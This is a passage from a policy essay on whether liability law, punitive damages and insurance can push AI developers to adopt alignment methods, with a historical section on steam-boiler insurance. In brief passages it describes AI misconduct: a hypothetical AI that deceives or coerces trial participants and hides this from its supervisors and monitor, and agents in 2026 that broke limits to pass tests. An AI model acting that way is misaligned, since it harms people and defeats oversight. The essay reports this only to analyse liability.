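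Illinois SB 3444, which OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed, concerns much larger harms. It would shield developers of the most advanced models from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer must have published its safety and transparency reports and must not have caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. The shield could cover the $10 billion loss in the earlier example, in which case victims would have to prove that leaving out the method was reckless. They might succeed if the company knew that the method worked and skipped it to save money, but a developer that had only been negligent, for example by misjudging the risk, would pay nothing.

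## Developers who could not pay: liability for very large harms

Even when no law shields a developer from liability, victims who win in court can collect only what the developer has. A company that can't pay the damages a court could award is called judgment-proof, and it has too little reason to prevent harms that large.

Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) gives the example of someone who owns $30,000. A judgment for $100,000 would cost them no more than a judgment for $30,000, because either would take everything. Similarly, a utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on running it safely, because it could lose at most $100 million even if the plant did billions of dollars of damage.

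### A worthwhile method that a developer would refuse

Shavell's model compares what is best for society with what is best for the company. Suppose a company spends *x* a year on precautions, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and the accident would do harm *h*. Society does best when the company chooses *x* to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

If the company is liable for every accident it causes, but its assets *y* are smaller than *h*, it will minimise this instead:

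*x* + *p*(*x*) × *y*

If a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, an extra dollar of precaution saves it less than it saves society as a whole. The company therefore spends too little on precaution, and if its assets are small enough, it spends nothing.

Suppose a proven alignment method costs $1 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. Expected harm falls by $5 billion a year, five times what the method costs. But a developer with only $20 billion to lose treats the disaster as a $20 billion loss. The method saves that developer an expected $100 million a year, so the developer declines to spend $1 billion on it. The method pays for itself only if the developer has more than $200 billion at stake.

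The problem is milder under negligence, because a developer that used the method would not be liable at all. The method would then save it 1% of its stake each year instead of 0.5%, so the break-even point falls to $100 billion. But because the method only halves the risk, victims relying on statistics alone would again fall just short of proving that it would have prevented the disaster.

A developer with little to lose also has little reason to buy insurance. Without the method, full cover against the $1 trillion disaster would cost $10 billion a year at a fair price. The developer's own expected loss is only $200 million a year, so 98% of the premium would protect other people. If it buys no insurance, it can't save on premiums by adopting the method, so *P* in the adoption condition is zero.

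### Could AI companies pay $20 billion?

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, December 2025) examines whether the leading AI companies are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they might owe. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance but did not fund the research. He asked whether each developer could pay a liability of $20 billion, which he thinks is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. The largest single policies, for businesses such as airlines and nuclear operators, seem to be in the low billions, and a few companies combine several of them.

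Trout used financial figures from around mid-2025. He considered Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon safe from bankruptcy because each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. They mostly own algorithms and brands, which creditors may struggle to sell, and their employees can leave. He was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Either might raise the money if its investors stayed confident, but OpenAI could quickly go bankrupt if its investors rushed to withdraw.

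Anthropic could now pay far more than when Trout put its value at about $60 billion. thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes the prospectus for the company's public share sale, which lists $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June 2026. Its share sales in November raised about $119.5 billion before expenses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). About $2 billion of that would have gone to founders selling some of their own shares. Anthropic therefore had roughly $250 billion, less whatever it had spent since June, and could pay a $20 billion judgment several times over. In the worked example, it might have enough at stake for the method to be worth its cost.

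OpenAI is not publicly traded, so outsiders know less about what it could pay. EconoTimes reports that it was seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, below its previous target. At that valuation, it could probably raise $20 billion in ordinary times.

Small developers are no better able to pay for very large harms than they were when Trout wrote. Character.AI's buyer agreed to pay $24.7 million, which is less than a jury might award in a single serious case.

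Governments could require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets or insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules may wrongly exclude those with few assets. He also finds that compulsory insurance tends to encourage care when insurers can observe their customers' care, but can weaken the incentive to take care when they can't. In the example, a $200 billion asset minimum would leave only a handful of developers in business, while $20 billion of compulsory insurance would increase the method's savings by at most $100 million a year. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophe could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

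### Why victims can't collect a valuation

The November share sale valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, or $1.1 trillion without counting stock options and restricted shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. Either figure is larger than the harm in the example, but victims could not collect that amount, because a valuation mostly reflects the profits investors expect over many years. Creditors can take a bankrupt company's cash and equipment, and sell the business or keep it running. But the business may be worth little if its model has just caused a disaster and customers or regulators no longer want it to operate.

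Valuations can also fall a long way without any disaster. Investors had expected Anthropic to be worth $2 trillion, but that figure fell by about $500 billion before trading began. WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) reports that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had fallen by more than 11% since early October. After a catastrophe, a developer would need to raise money when investors had most reason to refuse.

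Other creditors would compete with the victims for what remained. Anthropic has committed nearly $900 billion to computing over the long term, according to BOL News' *Anthropic IPO*. An earlier Wall Street Journal report, quoted by thezvi, put Anthropic's cloud agreements at around $450 billion over seven to ten years and said the company can't cancel most of them. Suppose a bankruptcy court had $250 billion to divide in proportion between victims owed $1 trillion and cloud companies owed $450 billion. The victims would receive about $172 billion, or 17 cents for each dollar of harm. They might receive more if the cloud companies could rent the computers to someone else and so claimed less, but lenders with a claim on particular assets would usually be paid first, leaving less for the victims.

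The valuation still matters for deterrence, because shareholders could lose all of it even if the victims received little. Shavell's model counts only the assets a company has when the accident happens. Trout describes later work by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who also count the future profits that owners lose when a company fails. If a disaster would wipe out all $1.5 trillion of Anthropic's value, the method in the example would save its shareholders an expected $7.5 billion a year, far more than it costs.

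This seems a good reason to doubt that the most valuable developers are indifferent to catastrophe. But much of the loss would come from the collapse of the business and would occur even if no victim sued. In the adoption condition, that part of the loss belongs in *S* (sales), not *D* (damages).

Evans and Gilpatric's model can also give the opposite result. A company that mainly fears bankruptcy from a lawsuit may take even more care than society needs. A company that mainly fears running out of money for ordinary commercial reasons takes less care than its limited assets alone would predict, because spending on safety makes that more likely. Trout thinks many AI start-ups are in the second position, since falling behind a rival is a more immediate threat than a rare disaster. Anthropic now has a large reserve, but according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, slower growth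 could still leave it short of cash, because many of its infrastructure costs are fixed while its revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models.

The incentive is weaker still because one developer's accident can harm its rivals. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A careful developer could therefore lose much of its value because of a careless one. The careless developer would ignore its rivals' losses when deciding whether to pay for the method, unless courts made it cover those losses, and courts seldom do so for damage to an industry's reputation.

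### Owners and subsidiaries

Limited liability means that shareholders normally lose no more than they paid for their shares. Trout considered xAI better able to pay $20 billion than most start-ups, partly because its backer Elon Musk had a fortune of about $374 billion. But a court could not ordinarily make Musk pay the company's debts, so he would have to choose to rescue it. Similarly, people harmed by Claude could not collect from Google and Amazon merely because they own shares in Anthropic.

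A large company can use the same rule by doing its riskiest work in a subsidiary. Suppose a company with $500 billion at stake puts that work in a subsidiary with $5 billion. If courts uphold the separation, the expected saving from the method falls from $2.5 billion to $25 million a year. The company would then refuse a method it would otherwise have bought.

Putting the dangerous work in a separate subsidiary might not protect the parent company. Courts can make the parent pay if it has abused the arrangement, and the parent is liable for its own carelessness if it trained the model or directed the work. A disaster could also ruin the parent's reputation whatever the court decided. Still, companies seem to respond to limits on what they can lose. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem, and one of them found that compulsory insurance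 can improve results.

### Expecting a rescue

A developer may also expect the government to pay for part of a disaster. Suppose a company has $300 billion at stake but believes there is a 50% chance that a rescue would protect its owners completely. It would then act as if it had $150 billion at stake, and the method would no longer be worth $1 billion a year.

Trout argues that this expectation is reasonable only if the disaster is large enough to force the government to act and the industry seems too important to let fail. He thinks AI could meet the first condition and is increasingly likely to meet the second, since American administrations of both parties have treated it as vital to the economy and national security. The government could also help without a bailout, by paying to contain the accident and care for its victims, or by giving the company cheap loans and new contracts.

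Trout looked briefly at the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico and found that any such rescue seemed quite limited, although the companies did rely on the government's emergency services and funds. A government could also respond to an AI disaster by punishing the industry. The more a developer fears a crackdown, the less it can count on a rescue, and a crackdown may be easier to imagine after the break-ins of 2026.

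### Harms beyond any court

Liability gives a developer, however rich, no extra reason to prevent a disaster that would leave nobody to sue or be sued. Anthropic's prospectus acknowledges that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. thezvi points out that the company's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. A less extreme disaster could also undermine liability if it stopped the courts from working or destroyed the records that victims needed.

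The people who run AI companies have their own lives at stake, but they can still disagree about how likely the disaster is. An executive who thinks the chance is negligible would not pay $1 billion a year to halve it, and the threat of damages would not correct the mistake.

Once an accident would take everything a company has, liability also gives it no extra financial reason to prevent a larger one. A company with $250 billion would lose the same amount in a $250 billion accident as in a $10 trillion one. If the two were equally likely, halving the chance of either would save it the same amount on average. If the smaller accident were a little more likely, or cheaper to prevent, a company that cared only about money would try to prevent that one first.

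### Managers and small probabilities

Even a company with enough at stake depends on its managers to act on small probabilities. In the example, a manager who refuses the method and leaves after four years has a 96% chance of leaving before any disaster. The company will have saved $4 billion, and the manager may have received several bonuses for the savings. Adopting the method would raise the chance of four years without a disaster only to 98%, a difference nobody at the company could see.

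Trout reviews research on why people handle small risks of catastrophe badly. People often treat a very small probability as zero, though they sometimes exaggerate it. Confident people also assume their own risk is below average. Older industries that have suffered catastrophes tend to manage these risks better. AI companies are young, and investors have rewarded their founders for optimism. Founders' large shareholdings should make them think further ahead than hired managers do, but owning shares doesn't correct a mistaken belief that the danger is tiny.

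Trout and Gabriel Weil had argued before that developers' inability to pay damages was the main problem, and Trout was surprised to conclude that it wasn't. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of a major accident. That is an intuition about two unusual people, not evidence, but it matters for the whole argument about courts. If it is right, the rise in developers' wealth since 2025 may have increased what victims could collect without much changing how developers behave.

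### Accidents that developers can pay for

Large developers now have a great deal to lose, and most accidents would cost far less than $1 trillion. If Anthropic caused a $20 billion accident and lost in court, it could pay the victims in full. For accidents of that size, *D* can therefore reflect all the harm that victims prove.

This could be enough to get developers to adopt a method that also prevents disasters. Suppose the method in the example also cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 15% to 3%. That saves $1.2 billion a year in expected damages, which is more than the method costs. Even a developer with only $20 billion would adopt it, and this would also lower the risk of a $1 trillion disaster at no extra cost. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that the two kinds of accident may have related causes. Agents that ignored limits to pass a test might ignore them for other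 reasons when they could do more damage.

But a cheaper technique might prevent ordinary accidents without reducing the chance of a disaster. If a $200 million monitoring system stopped the same $10 billion accidents, the method would cost $800 million more than that system, and only its effect on disaster risk could justify the difference. That effect would save a developer with $250 billion at stake $1.25 billion a year, so it would still pay for the method. It would save a developer with $20 billion at stake only $100 million, so that developer would buy the monitoring system instead. Weil's proposal for punitive damages after near misses is meant to change the second developer's decision by charging it for the disaster risk while it can still pay.

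## Gabriel Weil's proposal: strict liability and punitive damages

Courts could charge a developer beforehand for the risk of a disaster it couldn't pay for. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes doing this through lawsuits over smaller accidents. If an AI system hurt people in a way that suggested it could easily have done far more harm, its developer would compensate them and also pay punitive damages for the larger risk it had taken. Some of that money could go into an AI safety fund. Weil has since retitled the paper *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, and the Oregon Law Review is due to publish it in 2027.

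### What American law leaves out

Victims of an AI accident usually have to prove negligence. Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the paper, that they would have to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Many victims will be unable to do this as long as nobody knows how to make very capable systems safe.

Product liability offers victims limited help. It is strict for manufacturing defects, such as a cracked bottle, but an AI model rarely fails because one copy differs from the rest. Victims would have to argue that the design was defective, and most courts would then ask whether a reasonable alternative design existed. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil adds that product liability covers only what a company sells. The research model behind most of the Hugging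 Face attack was never for sale.

Courts also have no way to collect damages for harms that would bankrupt the developer or stop the courts themselves from working. Punitive damages could fill this gap, but courts award them only for malice or recklessness, and Weil finds no precedent for basing them on risks that never materialised.

### Dynamite, tigers and AI models

Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that strict liability should apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Under this rule, someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger must pay for any injuries that result, even after taking every reasonable precaution. American courts apply it to activities they consider abnormally dangerous.

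The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law that courts often follow, allows strict liability for an activity that meets two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Weil thinks frontier AI is clearly not in common usage, because it takes so much computing power to train and run. The dispute would then be about how dangerous it is. He believes judges could accept his view without departing from existing law, but doubts they will until they are more convinced of the danger.

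Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, is more sceptical. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers, which would make it harder to call them uncommon. He also notes that courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than use them. That would give more protection to a developer whose customer misused a model than to a developer whose own agents broke into another company.

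Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm their models do, although they collect only part of the benefit. A company that had to pay for every death after a plausible but mistaken diagnosis might stop its model from discussing symptoms, even if patients were better off with it. Weil would subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't stop the developer from making its model refuse risky questions. He seems right about medical advice, but the objection is weaker for an agent that deceives people or attacks computers, since hardly anyone benefits from that behaviour.

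Other scholars disagree about how far strict liability should go. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would make manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries arising from AI, regardless of fault. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would use different rules for different harms. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off if it raised their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety was worth.

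### How a court would calculate the award

Weil's punitive damages are a greater departure from existing law. He gives the formula in Weil (2024), *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*)

*S* is one victim's punitive award (not the *S* for sales in the adoption condition). *N* is the expected harm for which damages would be too large to collect, as a reasonable developer would have estimated it when training or deploying the system. *CP* is the victim's ordinary compensation, and *CT* is the total harm the system was expected to cause for which damages would be small enough to collect.

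*EP* measures how much precautions against this victim's injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only a tenth. *EA* is the average *EP* over all the collectable harms.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the example of an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors and from the AI system that monitors it. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 people. If the court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, *N* is $2 billion, and each victim receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 in compensation.

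The last part of the formula sets how the charge is divided among accidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *N* is $100 million and that a system's two faults, deceiving patients and misstating doses, are expected to do equal harm. *EP* is 1 for deception and 0.2 for misstated doses, so *EA* is 0.6. Of the $100 million, the developer would pay about $83 million in deception cases and about $17 million in dosing cases. It would therefore gain most from preventing deception, which would also do most to prevent a catastrophe.

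In the clinical trial example, an accident has already happened. Many risky deployments would cause no accident, so their developers would pay nothing. The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell had already argued that punitive damages should make up for wrongdoers who escape liability, so that if only one in ten is held liable, that one pays ten times the harm.

For AI, this logic leads to enormous awards. Suppose, in an example that is not Weil's, that a deployment has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people. If each life is valued at $10 million, the expected loss is $80 billion. If one in ten such deployments leads to a case that a court can compensate, damages in that case must total $800 billion for developers to pay for the whole risk on average.

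Weil's formula gives this result if *CT* is the harm expected before deployment. If the accident has a 10% chance of happening and does $100 million of harm, *CT* is $10 million, so the victims' actual losses are ten times *CT*. But Weil also writes that estimating *CT* means measuring the harm the system has done. On that reading, the award would be only $80 billion, and developers would pay an average of $8 billion for each deployment that carried an $80 billion risk.

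American law could reduce the award to nothing, because almost no state lets anyone sue for what a life was worth to the person who lost it. Relatives can sue for their own losses, but a painless extinction would leave no relatives, so the compensation for it would be zero. Weil doubts that judges would apply the rule so literally, but would prefer legislators to change it.

### Awards that nobody could pay

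An $800 billion award is more than three times the roughly $250 billion that Anthropic could have raised in cash and investments after its share sale. The award is meant to make up for damages that courts could not collect after a disaster, but they might not be able to collect the award either.

The problem is worse for smaller developers, such as the one with $20 billion in the earlier example. The $200 million monitoring system and the $1 billion alignment method both left it with a 3% yearly chance of a $10 billion accident, but only the method halved the 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm from a disaster is $10 billion a year with monitoring and $5 billion with the method. To cover that harm, courts would have to award punitive damages of $333 billion per accident with monitoring, or $167 billion with the method. Either award would take everything the developer has,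 so it would still choose the cheaper monitoring system.

Weil proposes compulsory liability insurance, with the required cover rising with a model's dangerous capabilities. A regulator could test a model, estimate the worst harm it might do and decide how much cover its developer needs. A developer that couldn't afford the policy, or persuade investors to put up enough money instead, couldn't deploy the model. In the example, using the method would lower a fair premium for the punitive damages by $5 billion a year, far more than the extra $800 million the method costs.

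Insurance would also put a price on the risk before any accident happens. Weil wants this because some executives may dismiss catastrophic risk or expect no lawsuits before a catastrophe. He thinks an insurer would be more cautious, since its business depends on not underestimating losses.

Weil's paper assumed that a developer could insure harms of up to $1 trillion, but he told AXRP that liability policies seemed to stop at about $10 billion. He suggests that courts start from a low limit and let developers prove they can insure more. The insurance requirement could effectively ban the most dangerous models until someone found the money to cover their potential harms. Some states, including California, also forbid insurers to pay punitive damages, so legislators would have to change that rule.

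### Could developers hide the warning signs?

The scheme depends on small accidents coming before large ones, but a developer might find it cheaper to prevent only the small ones. Weil gives the example of a company whose tests suggest that a new model is misaligned. The company could quickly train away the one failure it had noticed, retrain the model more thoroughly at greater cost, or wait until researchers had better tools. The first option is cheap but would almost certainly leave the underlying fault in place.

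When a commenter raised a similar worry about his summary, Weil agreed that developers could have strong incentives to eliminate warning signs without doing much about the catastrophic risk. His formula is meant to prevent this. If a cheap fix makes accidents rarer but leaves *N* unchanged, the punitive damages for each remaining accident rise, so the expected total doesn't fall.

This works only while the developer can pay. In the example, the monitoring system cut the chance of an accident from 15% a year to 3%, which would raise the punitive award from $67 billion to $333 billion. A developer with $250 billion could pay the smaller award but not the larger one, so it would avoid paying part of the award by making accidents rarer. Weil acknowledges that a developer that prevented every small accident would pay no punitive damages. He says that his scheme can work without many accidents,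 because expecting them is enough to change what companies do, but that other policies would have to deal with catastrophes that give no warning.

Ramakrishnan raises a related problem. The threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. In 2026, Anthropic voluntarily reviewed its test runs and announced the break-ins it found. If such a review could add billions to a later damages award, a company's lawyers might advise against it. Weil's test also counts what a developer should have known, so ignorance is a weaker defence, but it is hard to prove what a review would have found if nobody carried it out. Ramakrishnan concludes that governments or neutral experts need to check whether developers are investigating properly.

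### Judges, juries and tiny probabilities

In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court overturned $145 million in punitive damages awarded on top of $1 million in compensation. It said few awards much above nine times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process. The clinical trial awards are 200 times the compensation. If courts limited them to nine times, the victims would receive $90 million in total, less than 5% of the $2 billion risk.

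Weil replies that due process partly concerns fair warning, which a statute could give. He also points out that courts have sometimes allowed higher ratios. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), for example, the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages although the victim had lost only $19,000, partly because the scheme could have cost far more if it had succeeded. But TXO had tried to cheat another company. A developer that took reasonable care and still had an accident would have a much stronger defence.

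Juries would also have to estimate *N*. Weil suggests that experts test whether a system could follow particular routes to catastrophe and how likely it would be to try. Adding up the expected harm from each route would give a minimum estimate, because the experts would miss some routes. Jurors would have to judge the risk as it looked at deployment, even though the accident might make it seem obvious in hindsight. The California judges who ruled for Gilead doubted that juries could do this with decisions about drugs.

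Weil argues that errors in damage awards don't matter much unless they are systematically too high or too low, because developers respond to the award they expect. But when probabilities are very small, errors that look balanced may still make the average award too high. If the correct probability is one in a million, half of juries might estimate one in ten million and the other half one in 100,000. In the $80 billion example, they would put the expected loss at $8 billion and $800 billion, which average $404 billion, about five times the correct figure.

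The economist Robin Hanson proposed a more mechanical rule, which he called "foom liability", after the idea that an AI could improve itself extremely quickly. Under his formula, the award grows exponentially with the number of items an accident meets on a checklist of ways AI might kill everyone. If each item multiplied the award by four, meeting three would multiply it by 64.

Hanson's rule leaves juries less discretion, which Weil believes was its purpose. Weil objects that the formula is arbitrary, that it gives every item equal weight, and that many items are matters of degree, so juries would still have to use their judgement. Another problem is that a developer using a proven alignment method would pay as much after an accident as a careless rival if the same items applied, whereas Weil's *N* would be lower for the careful developer. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, suggested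 working out a simple rule that approximates Weil's formula. Weil thought such a rule would be very useful and that legislators could require juries to follow it, but said nobody yet knew enough to write one.

### Lawsuits or regulation?

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in Lawfare that tort law should play a subsidiary role, filling gaps until governments regulate frontier AI properly. According to Weil, they doubted that lawsuits could deal with very large harms or develop fast enough, feared that strict liability would hold back innovation, and worried that reckless developers would ignore the threat of liability.

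Weil wants tort law to be the centrepiece instead. He agrees that courts alone may be too slow, so he would have legislators announce the rules before the first accident. Regulators also have to estimate the risk, he argues, but earlier and with less evidence, and then decide what companies should do about it. Strict liability leaves that decision to the companies, which know more about their models than any government does.

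When an accident could bankrupt a developer, a negligence rule can deter the developer better than strict liability, because a careful developer isn't liable at all. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article gives the example of a company with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, and the other, which is more profitable, has a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the company has no reason to choose the safer release, because either accident would bankrupt it. A negligence rule would give it a reason, and so could Weil's punitive damages, since the expected harm is $10 billion for the safer release and $50 billion for the other. But punitive damages would work only if the company or its insurer could pay them.

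Weil concedes that regulation is good at getting companies to use well-established safety practices, but says it is poor at getting them to look for new ones, and that negligence liability has the same weakness. Once informed outsiders accept an alignment method, a regulator could require it, and a court could find a company negligent for leaving it out. Weil's scheme would therefore add most while developers are still looking for a method, or afterwards if one of them could do better than the accepted standard.

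### What legislatures have done

Weil expects legislators, not judges, to make the largest changes, but he knows that American tort reform laws almost always reduce liability. He also found that many state legislators were afraid to oppose the technology industry. Judges have not adopted Polinsky and Shavell's argument either. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* reports that a July 2026 study of 559 federal court opinions involving AI found that judges had relied mainly on existing doctrines.

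Weil hopes that a frightened public might start to consider bans on the most powerful models, and that making companies pay for the risks they create would then look moderate. He has also suggested putting strict liability to voters in California, where getting a proposal on the ballot is fairly easy.

Some states made it easier to sue AI companies in 2025 and 2026, but the laws and bills that Ramakrishnan lists mostly concern smaller harms. California now lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. Michigan legislators proposed a similar right for minors, with punitive damages, and a Florida bill would have allowed claims of up to $10,000 per violation. The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, according to Zurich's *AI poses new challenge for product liability*. This leaves the revised Product Liability Directive as consumers' main route to compensation.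 *New product liability in the Age of AI* (de Boiscuillé, 2026) calls that directive an updated version of an old regime.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill that comes closer to Weil's plan. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable when an AI model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or does at least $1 billion of property damage. Illinois SB 3444 would protect developers from liability at similar thresholds. The model bill would also void contracts that make customers reimburse a developer, so that developers keep an incentive to make their models safer.

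But the bill's strict liability applies only to catastrophic harm, whereas Weil wants to charge developers for accidents that could have been much worse. The institute's summary mentions civil penalties, but neither punitive damages for near misses nor compulsory insurance, so the bill would do little about developers that can't pay.

### What the scheme would do for a proven method

If a legislature passed Weil's whole plan, a developer could benefit from using an alignment method even if no court ordered it to. In the example, the method halves *N*, which saves $5 billion a year in expected punitive damages, as long as the developer or its insurer can pay them. The saving counts towards *D* (damages), or towards *P* (premiums) if the developer has insurance. A jury or insurer would still have to believe that the method works, which should be easier if the method is proven.

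Under strict liability, victims would also have to prove only that the AI system caused their injury, not that the method would probably have prevented it. Because Weil's rule covers training as well as deployment, developers would have a reason to use the method even on research models they never intend to sell.

A company that kept its method secret could also earn more by licensing it. Competitors without the method would pay more in punitive damages or premiums, so they should be willing to pay a large part of what the method would save them to license it.

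Weil's proposal would not affect developers whom victims can't sue. He suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's court judgments, but he accepts that it may not be feasible. If a government took over an AI company, victims could sue only with the government's permission. Weil doubts that the government would agree, or that the threat of damages would much affect its decisions if it believed it was in an arms race.

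## Steam boilers, electrical fires and nuclear plants: when insurers set safety standards

Weil's plan needs insurers who can judge how dangerous an AI model is and charge its developer accordingly. Once a proven alignment method exists, insurers could take the simpler step of refusing to cover developers who don't use it. Insurers have spread safety methods in roughly this way before, first for steam boilers, then for electrical equipment and nuclear plants, though they have also insured ships that were unfit to sail.

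### Steam boilers

Recorded boiler explosions in Britain rose from 104 in the 1840s to 483 in the 1860s, and deaths from 209 to 710, according to Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*. Better records explain part of the increase, but deaths seem to have grown faster than the use of steam power. Some users put bricks on the safety valves to raise the pressure. One factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers. Coroners' juries usually called the deaths accidental, and the engineer William Fairbairn complained that owners often took such a verdict as "a licence for a repetition of neglect".

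Engineers already knew a good deal about the causes of boiler explosions. Between 1831 and 1836, researchers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used federal money to test boilers to destruction in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water inside a boiler turned into explosive gas. But Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) recount in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* that the institute printed only 500 copies of the report, apart from instalments in its journal. Few people on the river steamboats had heard of it. Many of the people who needed the findings did not get them until 1849, more than a decade later, when the government printed 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from the old one.

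In 1855 a group in Manchester began inspecting its members' boilers, but it paid them nothing if one exploded. A British company began offering both inspections and insurance in 1859. In Hartford, Connecticut, a club of young businessmen was debating the same combination. They reasoned that inspections would make boilers safer, and that insurance would give owners a reason to accept inspections and the insurer a reason to do them well. This led to the founding of the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (HSB) in 1866. By its own account, HSB also wrote standards that manufacturers soon used to design and build boilers.

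Premiums rose only a little with the danger. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, written for the company's fiftieth anniversary, gives the example of a plant with two boilers and $4,000 of cover, which would have paid $40 a year at 80 pounds per square inch and up to $60 at higher pressures. The extra $20 a year probably persuaded few owners to run their boilers at lower pressure.

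The inspections did more to reduce losses. By 1916 boiler insurers were spending about half their premium income on them, and Fitch warned that any serious attempt to cut that spending could raise losses by much more than it saved. In 1915 inspectors found 178,992 defects and classed 22,077 of them as dangerous. The defects included 1,489 overloaded safety valves.

The number of explosions the insurers prevented is harder to establish. In April 1869 Hartford had 2,500 boilers in its care, and only one had been slightly damaged in the past month, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*. But American factories had tens of thousands of steam engines by then, so the company had reached only a small minority. Explosions also became more frequent. They occurred almost every four days in the 1850s. In 1880 there were 170, which killed 259 people (Scientific American's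 *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*), and by 1897 there was one a day.

Much of that rise came from the spread of steam power, so it doesn't show that the inspections failed. A low explosion rate among insured boilers wouldn't show that they worked either, because Hartford could turn away the worst boilers and owners who invited an inspector in were probably more careful already. Fitch notes that explosions were especially common in sawmills, partly because boilers there received poor care.

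### Laws for owners who went without

Insurers could not inspect the boilers of owners who didn't want insurance. In November 1869 Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* called for a law requiring systematic inspection and allowing quick action against anyone who refused. Connecticut had already passed an inspection law, two years before the Hartford company opened and ten years after a factory explosion in Hartford (Demar, in *Fales & Gray Explosion Underscores Need for a Hartford Hospital*).

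Many other states waited longer. In 1905 a boiler explosion and fire at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The likely cause was a crack hidden between two overlapping plates. Massachusetts adopted detailed boiler rules in 1907, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a model code in 1915, which states and cities gradually wrote into law. The codes restricted overlapping joints because ordinary inspections could not reveal cracks hidden inside them.

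Most American cities and states now require boiler inspections, and almost all of those let insurers' employees do the inspections, according to Cincinnati Financial. An uninsured owner still has to have the boiler inspected.

Railways left most of their locomotive boilers uninsured, and these boilers had a very poor accident record. Fitch reports that explosions fell noticeably after a federal agency began supervising the boilers' design and inspection.

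Steamboats became much safer even before Congress passed an effective safety law. By Langlois and colleagues' figures, explosions per passenger and crew mile were about 80% lower in 1848–52 than in 1825–29. They credit many small improvements, such as a pump that kept the boilers supplied with water while the boat was stopped. Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852. The rate then fell by about another 70% over five years. The pump had come into wide use shortly before, so not all of that drop was due to the law. Still, the steamboats suggest that a useful safety method can spread through an industry without insurers, and that a law can make it spread faster.

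### Electrical fires

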